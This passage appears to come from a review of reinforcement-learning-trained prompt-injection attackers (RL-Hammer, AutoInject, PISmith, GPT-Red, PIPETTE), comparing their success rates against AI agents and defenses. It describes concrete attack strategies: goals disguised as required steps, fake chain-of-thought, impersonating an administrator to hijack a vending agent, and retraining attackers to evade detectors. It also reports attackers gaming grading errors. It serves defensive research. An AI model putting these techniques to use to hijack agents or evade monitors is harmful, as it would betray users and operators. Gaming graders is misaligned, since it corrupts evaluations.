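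RL-Hammer needs no warm-up data (a prepared set of example attacks). The researchers trained it on 310 InjecAgent cases and tested it on 100 others. The hand-written prompts they tried succeeded in at most 5% of cases on the targets below.

| Target | Attacker trained on this target | Attacker trained on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 98% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 7% |
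| GPT-5 | 72% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 38% |

The paper's text reports success rates of at least 80% on every target, but its results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are below 80%. The attacker for GPT-5 was also trained against GPT-5-mini.

Transfer varied widely, even between related models. An attacker trained on Meta-SecAlign 8B succeeded in 99% of cases on the 70B version, while one trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded on GPT-5. A high success rate after training therefore shows that a model has a weakness, but not that an attacker without access to that model would find it.

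InjecAgent is an easy setting for the attacker because the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. On AgentDojo, where the agent has all the tools of a workplace, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best hand-written message succeeded in 21% and 12%. The agents completed only 63% and 40% of the attacker's goals when given them as ordinary user requests, so some attacks failed because the agent could not do the task at all.

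Training is expensive. With 310 goals, 8 injections per goal and 40 passes through the data, it involves

$$310 \times 8 \times 40 = 99{,}200$$

injections, each tried on both targets. Wen and colleagues point out that a provider might notice so many attacks and ban the account. A developer testing its own model does not have this problem, and defense papers now retrain RL-Hammer against their own models as an adaptive test. They don't all count success in the same way. *Heads of Security* (2026) counts an attack if the agent's first tool call names the attacker's tool, while Wen and colleagues also required the correct parameters.

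The researchers also tested RL-Hammer against four detectors. A filter for improbable text caught none of its injections, two detectors built for prompt injection caught 16% and 17%, and a language-model judge caught 85%. After the researchers retrained the attacker with an added reward for getting past the judge, it evaded all four detectors completely and still succeeded 97% of the time. The target was apparently undefended Llama 3.1 8B, since the baseline success rates match that model's. Evading detectors while also hijacking a well-defended agent may be harder.

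### AutoInject: learning from comparisons between failures

AutoInject adds a short suffix to a hand-written AgentDojo message. Its attacker trains on one pair of user task and injection task at a time, using up to 260 queries and stopping early if a suffix gets the agent to complete both tasks. It therefore works more like a search method that improves its proposals as it runs. Covering all 949 pairs in the current AgentDojo could take almost 247,000 queries per target, so AutoInject loses most of the benefit of training an attacker once unless the attacker reuses the finished suffixes.

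The reward for each suffix has three parts:

$$R = 0.7\, r_{\text{sec}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{pref}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{sec}}$ records whether the agent carried out the injection task, and $r_{\text{util}}$ whether it completed the user's task. The third part, $r_{\text{pref}}$, comes from GPT-4o-mini in most of the tests. It is the probability the model gives that the new suffix is more likely to work than the best one so far. Two suffixes that both failed can therefore receive different rewards. The weight $\gamma$ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 once the search has used half its queries, so that real results count for more later.

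In the example of eight failures, suppose the comparison slightly favors one suffix and rates the other seven equally, and the user's task turns out the same each time. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the favored suffix again gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, however small the difference. Lowering $\gamma$ has no effect, because $\gamma$ cancels out when no other part of the reward varies. In such a group, a guess about which failure came closest updates the attacker as strongly as a real success would. AutoInject therefore depends on the quality of those guesses, much as TAP depends on its judge.

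An ablation on AgentDojo's Banking tasks suggests that the guesses help when real successes are rare.

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training the attacker | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Against GPT-4.1-nano, an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on nine in ten pairs through repeated attempts alone. Training and comparisons roughly doubled the success rate on the harder target.

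Across the full benchmark, AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.0% with GPT-4.1-nano and 11.5% with GPT-5-nano. The best hand-written messages succeeded on 23.6%, 20.5% and 1.6%, but unlike AutoInject's, they were not adjusted over 260 attempts. On the 32 hardest pairs for Meta-SecAlign 70B, AutoInject succeeded on seven and the best hand-written message on one.

With some targets, the agent completed more user tasks under attack than without one (e.g. 90% versus 80% with GPT-5-nano). With others it completed fewer (e.g. 42% versus 48% with Gemini 2.5 Flash). Chen, Zhang and Tramèr attribute the gains to the reward for completing the user's task. Their scoring probably contributes too, since it covers all the attempts on a pair, which gives the agent many chances to complete the user's task.

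They compared AutoInject with TAP on the 80 pairs and small models that Hofer and colleagues had used. On Qwen3-4B, AutoInject reached 42.5%, and TAP reached 36.6% with GPT-5-mini as its attacker. TAP had reached 44.6% with GPT-5 as its attacker, so this comparison does not establish that training beats search.

A closer test compared AutoInject with a genetic search like the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*, giving both the same attacker model, judge and query budget. The two methods did about equally well on the small models, but on GPT-5-nano's Banking tasks AutoInject reached 36.6% and the genetic search 13.9%. The genetic search used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write its candidates, whereas the original used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training may be particularly valuable when the attacker model is too weak to learn from feedback just by reading it.

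The researchers also trained AutoInject and RL-Hammer on GPT-5-nano and tested the resulting attacks on other models. On eight pairs from all four AgentDojo domains, AutoInject's suffixes succeeded 48.3% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 25.0% for RL-Hammer, and 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where RL-Hammer never succeeded. RL-Hammer did better on GPT-5-nano itself, with 25.0% against AutoInject's 10.0%. RL-Hammer had a budget of only 3,900 queries in this test, a small fraction of its original training, while AutoInject's suffixes came from five pairs chosen because attacks on them worked well. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 6.7% of the user tasks when AutoInject's suffixes were present, down from 50%, which a user would probably notice.

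One of the transferable suffixes was a nearly nonsensical string built around a Latin spelling of "hallelujah". It worked on 70 of the 949 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect it came from the example suffixes in the attacker's instructions.

### PISmith: varied attempts and rare successes

Yin, Geng and colleagues found that standard GRPO fails in two ways against a strong defense. First, if one injection happens to succeed, training makes similar text more likely, so the attempts become alike and the attacker stops exploring before it finds anything that works broadly. This is called entropy collapse, where entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Second, even when the attempts stay varied, the many failures outweigh the few successes during training.

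PISmith counters the collapse with a bonus for entropy, which grows as the success rate falls. The bonus switches off above a fixed level of entropy, since the attacker would otherwise collect it by writing random text. For the second problem, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by

$$\gamma(\bar r) = 1 + 4 \cdot \frac{0.5 - \bar r}{0.5} \qquad \text{when } \bar r < 0.5,$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. With one success in eight, $\bar r$ is 0.125 and the multiplier is 4. The successful injection's advantage rises from 2.65 to about 10.6, while each failure stays at −0.38. Once half the attempts succeed, the multiplier is 1 and the method behaves like standard GRPO again.

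The main test used Meta-SecAlign 8B on 13 benchmarks of question answering, retrieval and long documents, mostly without tools. The attacker trained on 100 cases from one benchmark, and its attempts succeeded 87% of the time on average across all 13. Without either technique, the average was 5%. Weighting alone gave 9% and the entropy bonus alone gave 57%, so weighting helps only when the attacker already succeeds some of the time. RL-Hammer's techniques reached 48% with the same attacker model and training data.

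The attacker's instructions were to present its goal as a newly required step of the user's task, so it did not have to discover its strategy from scratch. RL-Hammer had the same instructions in this test, so they do not explain the gap between the two methods. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether attacks succeeded, which makes the percentages less certain than results from AgentDojo's checks.

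The researchers also tested seven defenses added to Qwen3 4B, which has no defense of its own. PISmith's success per attempt stayed between 82% and 92% for five of them. DataFilter reduced it to 49% and Data Sentinel to 52%, but they also lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks from 74% to 63% and 55%, respectively. Against the weaker defenses, a search that drew on a library of known strategies did about as well as PISmith. The same search had succeeded only 21% of the time against Meta-SecAlign 8B, using an average of 114 queries per case.

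PISmith was trained on half of AgentDojo's Workspace injection tasks and tested on the full benchmark, apparently including the training pairs. It succeeded in 62% of single attempts on GPT-4o-mini, 64% on GPT-4.1-nano and 24% on GPT-5-nano. Adding training tasks from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, raised the success rate on GPT-5-nano to 52%, so the original 24% was due more to narrow training than to the model's defenses.

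Training budgets have a similar effect. Ma and colleagues ran RL-Hammer and PISmith with the same number of attempts as their AutoDojo search, then again with each attack's published budget. Both attacks did better against nearly every defense with the published budgets, and PISmith improved by a wide margin. AutoDojo was still the strongest attack against eight defenses.

### When every attempt fails

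All these tests used old models as targets. In *Climbing the Hill*, several of PISmith's developers trained both RL-Hammer and PISmith directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, then made ten attempts on each of AgentDyn's 560 cases. Neither attacker succeeded once. PISmith's multiplier has no effect on an advantage of zero, and the tricks RL-Hammer learned from its easy target did not work on the newer models.

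The researchers solved this by using PISmith to train one attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets. After training against GPT-5-nano and then GPT-5.6-Luna, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 87.5% of cases on GPT-5.6-Luna. A third stage of training, against GPT-5.6-Terra, brought its ten-attempt success rate on that model to 45.0%.

The intermediate targets have to be close enough in difficulty. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts on GPT-5.6-Terra. After the GPT-5.6-Luna stage, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, and 6.1% of tasks had at least one success in ten attempts, which gave it enough to learn from.

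Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano left the attacker with a 1.4% success rate on GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers' example injections for one task suggest why. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini told the agent to abandon the user's task, which strong models readily recognize as an attack. The one trained on GPT-5-nano kept the user's task and added the attacker's goal as a step to complete first.

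A score of zero from a trained attacker can therefore mean that the attacker never began to learn, so it is weak evidence that the target is robust. A trained attacker is also a good starting point for attacking the next model. Further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised success within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%, and the resulting attacker still reached 73.9% on version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injections. The researchers could not afford to train against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family. For GPT-Red, OpenAI trains defenders alongside the attacker, which is another way to keep the targets from being too hard for the attacker to learn from.

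### Different words, the same trick

A trained attacker tends to repeat one successful trick, a problem called mode collapse. RL-Hammer often converged on a fixed opening and closing around the attacker's goal, and Wen and colleagues note that one could copy this text and use it without the model. Thousands of such injections are little more useful than one to a developer who wants to find many weaknesses or train an agent on varied attacks.

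Wen and colleagues tried rewarding the attacker for varied injections. One measure of variety was BLEU, which scores how many word sequences two texts share. With BLEU in the reward, the similarity between injections fell from 0.56 to 0.02 and every attack still succeeded, but the attacker had mainly changed capitalization and wording. A second measure used numerical representations from another model to compare the meaning of whole texts. The attacker satisfied it by putting an unrelated trivia question in front of the same injection.

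A language-model judge did not detect the problem either. It classified 96% of injection pairs from the attacker trained without a variety reward as using the same strategy, but only 1% of pairs from the attacker that added trivia questions. The researchers found the repetition by reading the texts.

Separate training runs sometimes produced different tricks, so repeating the training can produce real variety, but each repeat requires a full training run. The problem extends beyond RL-Hammer. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that successful attacks from an untrained Qwen3 8B were slightly more varied than those from its best trained attacker. Adding a reward for variety improved some training runs but made others collapse and produce very poor attackers.

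## GPT-Red: OpenAI's attacker trained by self-play

RL-Hammer, AutoInject and PISmith learn from the target agent's outputs. A company that attacks its own agent can also let the attacker read the agent's private reasoning. In December 2025, OpenAI described such an attacker in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*. The attacker targeted the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf.

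### The Atlas attacker

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. It can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across the draft during a task. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary, before it submits a final version.

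OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outside users. If the agent reads a planted email and then finishes the user's task as normal, an outsider learns only that the attack failed. The reasoning could show whether the agent recognized the email as an attack, which would call for less suspicious wording, or took it for irrelevant text, which would call for a closer connection to the user's task. Without the reasoning, an outsider has to guess which change to make, and on a long task may fail many times before learning anything from a success.

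OpenAI calls this an "asymmetric advantage" and hopes to find weaknesses before anyone else does. The advantage also means the attacker's results would overstate what an equally skilled outsider could achieve.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent finds a planted email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and that some strategies were new to its human testers and absent from outside reports. OpenAI then trained the browser agent on the new attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and sent the updated agent to all Atlas users. OpenAI published no success rates with this account, so we can't tell how much the retraining helped.

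### What GPT-Red can see and change

OpenAI presented a more general attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *GPT-Red*, and OpenAI's blog post *GPT‑Red* (2026) adds several results.

GPT-Red writes both direct and indirect injections. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model as its user and tries to override the developer's instructions, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN. OpenAI's results for the two types differ greatly.

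For indirect injections, GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool response or a small set of files, such as a single search result or a downloaded market report. It is not allowed to change files that the agent is supposed to obey, such as a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will alter. Automatic checks reject attacks that break rules such as a length limit, and rejected attacks earn no reward.

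GPT-Red writes injections to files in a terminal. Another tool inserts a file's contents into the target's context and runs the target. This tool can return the target's full run, feedback from judge models and the probabilities the target assigned to its tokens. Those probabilities can show progress before any attack succeeds.

GPT-Red can write code, so it can also run many tests with one command. In one published example of direct injection, the target had to report the first European car brand in a message, and GPT-Red had to make it break that rule. GPT-Red wrote a script that tried five versions of a message five times each. Four versions made the target report the second brand every time, and the fifth did so once. GPT-Red submitted one of the four reliable versions.

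Wallace and colleagues measured how much this feedback helped an attacker model that had no special training. On direct-injection tasks, the model succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each result than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts. The gap widened as the number of queries grew.

### Training both sides

In the three systems of the previous section, GRPO updates only the attacker. In self-play, the attacker and its opponents train at the same time. One step goes as follows:

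1. Choose a task, a defender model, a place for the injection and a goal for the attacker, such as deleting a directory.
2. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and submit a final injection.
3. Check that the injection follows the rules.
4. Insert it into the defender's run and let the defender continue from there.
5. Reward each side according to the outcome, and use reinforcement learning to update both.

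For indirect injections, the two rewards are not exact opposites.

| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the injection and finishes the user's task | No | Yes |
| Carries out the injection task | Yes | No |
| Ignores the injection but abandons the user's task | No | No |

A defender therefore can't earn a reward by giving up whenever something looks odd. The attacker has no incentive to find text that merely stops the agent from working, although a real attacker might want to do that.

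Self-play also eases the sparse-reward problem. *Climbing the Hill* needed a hand-picked series of increasingly robust targets, whereas defenders that improve during training provide such a series automatically. In one long run, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist a trick, then recovered when the attacker found another. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, and fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning, appeared only later.

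Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with two simpler ways of training a small GPT-5-series defender. One used an attacker model with fixed weights, and the other also let that attacker query the defender. Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender. The comparison used only direct injections, so the evidence that self-play itself helps against indirect injections is less complete.

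### Why OpenAI uses many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, the same mode collapse that affected RL-Hammer. An attacker trained against a defender that didn't change became good at attacking that defender, but it did worse against others and was more likely to repeat itself.

To solve this, the researchers trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. An attack that works on one defender may fail on the next, so the attacker has to test each one and find its weakness. To check this, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them. Google has tried the more direct approach of rewarding new techniques.

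Finding varied attacks on one model is a separate ability from tailoring attacks to different models. To assess variety, Wallace and colleagues rely on reading GPT-Red's attempts, which they describe as strongly diverse even within a single task. This is sensible, given that automatic measures of variety failed for RL-Hammer, but it gives no number for comparing GPT-Red with other attackers.

### Environments and computing power

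Most of the training tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training material. The researchers take a task that teaches a model to browse, use email and calendars, call a developer's tools or write code, and give the attacker control of one piece of outside content. OpenAI can therefore turn new tasks it creates for its products into attack scenarios with little extra work.

GPT-Red can also attack with images by calling an image generator to make, for example, a receipt that contains the correct figures and a planted instruction. An image that replaces a real document must preserve the facts the agent needs. This avoids a flaw in AgentDojo, where an injection can make the user's task impossible. GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-message attacks and jailbreaks than on text injections.

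GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and the defenders included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest documented training run for safety, but they give no absolute figure for its computing power. They mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would keep its general abilities, such as following instructions.

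### How the attacks reach GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to train GPT-5.6, a family of models that includes Sol, Terra and Luna. GPT-Red generated injections in the environments described above, and OpenAI added them to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, alongside tasks that teach ordinary skills. For one test, the researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation.

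Some earlier models had received a weaker form of this training. Wallace and colleagues date the first use of GPT-Red's precursors to GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's post dates it to GPT-5.3. Either way, GPT-5.1 had no such training, which makes it a favorable baseline for showing improvement.

### The comparison with human attackers

According to OpenAI's post, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. The scenarios came from the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, and OpenAI recreated them on its own systems with GPT-5.1 as the target. They contained only indirect injections, and neither the scenarios nor the attackers' goals had appeared in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI doesn't give the number of scenarios, so we can't calculate a margin of error.

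Wallace and colleagues include two more attackers in this comparison, both using GPT-5.5. The first wrote a single injection without access to the target and did about as well as the humans. The second could query the target and revise its injection, and it did much better. Part of the gap between 13% and 84% therefore comes from repeated access to the target rather than from self-play. Training seems to add something beyond that, because GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries.

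The 13% probably also depends on how successes were counted. The researchers describe the contest data as environments with human-written attacks, and say they removed each human attack and had a model write a new one. The 13% is therefore presumably an average over individual human attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. These two figures were far apart in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. A company that wants to know whether GPT-Red can replace a whole contest would need the second figure.

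Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is always better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the same contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This figure can't be compared directly with the 84%, which is a share of scenarios, not attempts.

### Unfamiliar agents and a vending machine

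The researchers also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models it had not trained against, the latest being GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded more often on the older GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. This is transfer to weaker related models, which Gray Swan's contest had already shown to be easier than transfer to stronger ones.

Another test used Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without attack training each tried to make it leak data in ten new scenarios. Both could attempt the scenarios in any order and apply lessons from one to the next, and each ran three times. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. This test isolates the effect of training better than the human comparison does because both attackers had equal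 access, though it covers only ten scenarios.

The vending-machine test involved a working system. Andon Labs, an AI company, had installed a machine in OpenAI's office, where an agent called Vendy sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers on Slack. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a simulation that closely matched it. It had three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the minimum allowed;
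- order a new item worth more than \$100 and offer it for 50 cents;
- cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red tried many messages in the simulation and then achieved all three goals on the real machine. Its attack used false information to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards when it published the result.

The attack on Vendy shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live business agent. But Vendy is only one agent, and few attackers would have such an accurate copy to practice on. The attack is also closer to direct than to indirect injection, because GPT-Red sent messages to Vendy, which is supposed to take requests from customers.

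### GPT-5.6's results against direct and indirect injections

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI doesn't name the earlier model or give either failure rate, so the drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. The earlier model was probably not GPT-5.5, since VentureBeat dates the GPT-5.5 system card to April 23, less than three months before the July announcement.

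The next table lists results from Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI's post, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which covers an August addition to the GPT-5.6 system card.

| Type | Attacks | Success against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | GPT-Red, average over attempts | 0.05% (Sol) |
| Direct | Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% |
| Indirect | GPT-Red, average over attempts | 3.77% (Sol), 3.32% (Terra), 2.94% (Luna) |
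| Indirect | Strongest attacks and unfamiliar task types, kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |
| Indirect | Human attacks from the contest, replayed | 0% |

Sol was about 75 times as likely to fail against an indirect attempt as against a direct one, so its 0.05% failure rate on direct attacks is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that reads strangers' emails. Success rates also varied widely among direct attacks. Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded about 80 times as often as the average direct attempt, but GPT-5.6 is still far more resistant to them than GPT-5.1, against which they succeeded 94.8% of the time.

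Fake chain-of-thought attacks fit the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge who wrote a text partly by its style. An attacker that can read the target's private reasoning has an obvious example to imitate, but others can evidently find this kind of attack too, since Ye and colleagues discovered it independently.

The hardest test in the table uses attacks kept out of training, including GPT-Red's most successful injections, one unused dataset from each type of task, and all of the agentic coding tasks. Wallace and colleagues note that some tests contain ambiguous cases or grading errors, so even a perfect model might not score 100%. Their attackers also learned to exploit such errors. When one developer rule banned Unicode symbols, an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation.

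OpenAI says that the training left GPT-5.6's general abilities unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

### Resistance to GPT-Red and to other attackers

A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks may learn to recognize them without becoming much harder for others to attack. Some of OpenAI's results suggest otherwise. None of the human attacks from the contest worked on GPT-5.6 after the researchers corrected a grading error. Robustness also improved on agentic coding tasks, which GPT-5.6's injection training left out, and on Tensor Trust, a public collection of direct attacks from an online game. But the human attacks and Tensor Trust are fixed lists that predate GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red or a closely related model generated the attacks in the other five direct-injection benchmarks.

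Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might resist planted text, the text's source and its resemblance to known attacks. The published examples of GPT-5.6's reasoning don't show which reason explains its resistance. In several, the model labels the planted text as a malicious injection and returns to the user's task, which it could do for either reason.

GPT-Red can revise an injection after seeing how GPT-5.6 responds, but it had finished learning before OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks, so the defender moved second, in the terms of *The Attacker Moves Second*. A stricter test would train a new attacker against the finished model, as *Climbing the Hill* did from outside OpenAI.

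Their attacker's success rates within ten attempts, 87.5% on GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0% on GPT-5.6-Terra, are much higher than OpenAI's averages would predict. At 2.94% per attempt, ten independent attempts on Luna would succeed at least once about 26% of the time, and the same calculation gives 29% for Terra. The predictions would be lower still if some cases are easier than others. The benchmarks contain different tasks and goals, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the new attacker. Still, the Luna result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model that resists GPT-Red will resist any capable attacker.

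OpenAI plans to continue this process, using each more robust model as an opponent for the next attacker. This would eventually correct the order of training, but each new product would still reach users before an attacker had been trained against it.

### Outside tests and newer models

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests, and many of the benchmarks are internal too. Outsiders can still read about the method, attack the released models themselves and compare OpenAI's scores with those from other testers.

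OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, continued the GPT-Red training and resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in the GPT-Red tests, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

Gray Swan also tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an improvement by a factor of about three. The gain is smaller than in the internal test, partly because these figures count 15 attempts together. If the attempts were independent, the rates per attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%, which is still only a factor of 3.5. Astra is more robust on both tests, but the gain is much larger against the kind of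 attacker it trained with. Gray Swan's attacks were also a fixed collection, so an attacker that adapted to Astra might do better.

Half of the prompts in OpenAI's jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The same design would be useful for injection tests. Separate scores for the familiar and unfamiliar attackers would show directly how far resistance carries over from one to the other.

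The improvement is uneven across OpenAI's current models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's October results, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If Sol and Astra took the same indirect test, Sol fails about 14 times as often as Astra.

The low failure rates against GPT-Red are for the July versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. In August, OpenAI gave ChatGPT new versions of both models, while Codex kept the July ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August versions, reports that they did about as well as earlier ChatGPT models on injection tests that used known attacks on connected apps, search and function calling. OpenAI retired these tests a month later because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

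OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Astra's September scores don't automatically apply to its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Jailbreaks are a different kind of attack from injections, so this isn't evidence of weaker resistance to injections, but it shows that robustness can decline from one release to the next.

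## Finding different attacks and training agents on them: PIPETTE and AutoPI

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders partly to keep its attacks varied, on the assumption that an agent learns more from varied attacks. In experiments by He and colleagues, attackers with higher success rates often did not supply better training material. They attributed this largely to mode collapse, where an attacker settles on a few tricks and further successes with them teach the agent little. PIPETTE, which they published in November 2026, rewards an attacker for finding new strategies and trains the agent on the resulting attacks.

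### More successful attacks, less robust agents

The researchers ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 pairings of a user task with an injection task from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo with multi-step tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each attacker trained for 250 steps against an agent whose weights stayed fixed. Because He and colleagues wanted the injections themselves, they kept every one that worked at any point in training, whereas a tester usually keeps only the finished attacker.

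Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs at least once and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. Against Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith broke 27.32% of the pairs and RL-Hammer broke 25.18%.

The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways, by imitating its own actions on clean data and by reinforcement learning. They attacked the trained agents with three methods not used in training: TAP, genetic search, and ChatInject, a static attack that imitates chat template markers. The table shows the success rate of the most successful attack on each agent.

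| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the less robust agent in every setup except imitation on Qwen3-4B. But the test had only 40 AgentDojo pairs, so each pair accounts for 2.5 points. The 20-point gap comes from eight pairs, and the other gaps come from one or two. If the collections were equally good and the pairs were independent, even an eight-pair gap would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The results show that a higher attack success rate doesn't guarantee better training data, but they are weak evidence that PISmith's data are worse in general.

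The 40 pairs were also unusually vulnerable. The researchers chose them from pairs where static attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B, because running both searches on all 420 available pairs could take 209,160 agent runs per defense. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across AgentDojo.

Some of the 20-point gap may reflect lost ability, since an agent that does less is harder to hijack. After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 54.64% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 60.82% after training on PISmith's. Imitation training on either collection of attacks cut Llama's benign utility from 40.21% to about 16%, which makes its low attack success rates much less impressive.

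### Describing an injection by its strategy

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had applied the same few strategies to more tasks. A strategy here is a way of overriding the user's task, such as claiming that the task is already finished or disguising the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list. Two injections can use the same strategy in almost entirely different words. Account numbers and email addresses can also dominate comparisons of whole texts, so two attacks may look different only because their targets differ.

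PIPETTE compares strategies as follows:

1. A small language model reads each successful injection. For every strategy it identifies, it writes a name, quotes the relevant passage and explains how the passage redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm called dictionary learning finds 32 basic vectors, or strategy primitives. A weighted sum of a few primitives should approximately reproduce any of the explanations.
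4. A language model writes a description of each primitive, based on the explanations that contribute most to it.
5. For a new injection, the program finds the primitives that best reproduce its explanation. A grader model then rates, from 1 to 5, how completely their descriptions account for the way the injection works.

Dictionary learning solves

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}.$$

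The columns of $X$ are the explanation vectors, the columns of $D$ are the primitives, and $\Gamma$ contains the weights. The first term is the error in reproducing the explanations. The second term sums the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this push. An injection that mixes two strategies can then be represented as a combination of two primitives, without needing a primitive of its own.

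The grader is necessary because the algorithm can always find some combination of loosely related primitives, even for a strategy it has never encountered. The explainability score, $ES$, is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over the strategies in the injection.

### Rewarding unfamiliar strategies

The attacker's coverage reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times(1-ES),$$

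where success is 1 or 0. Suppose an injection works and the grader gives it a 2. The rating rescales to $(2-1)/4=0.25$, so the coverage reward is 0.75. A successful injection with a rating of 5 earns no coverage reward. Neither does a failed one, however original, which keeps the attacker from collecting rewards for unusual nonsense.

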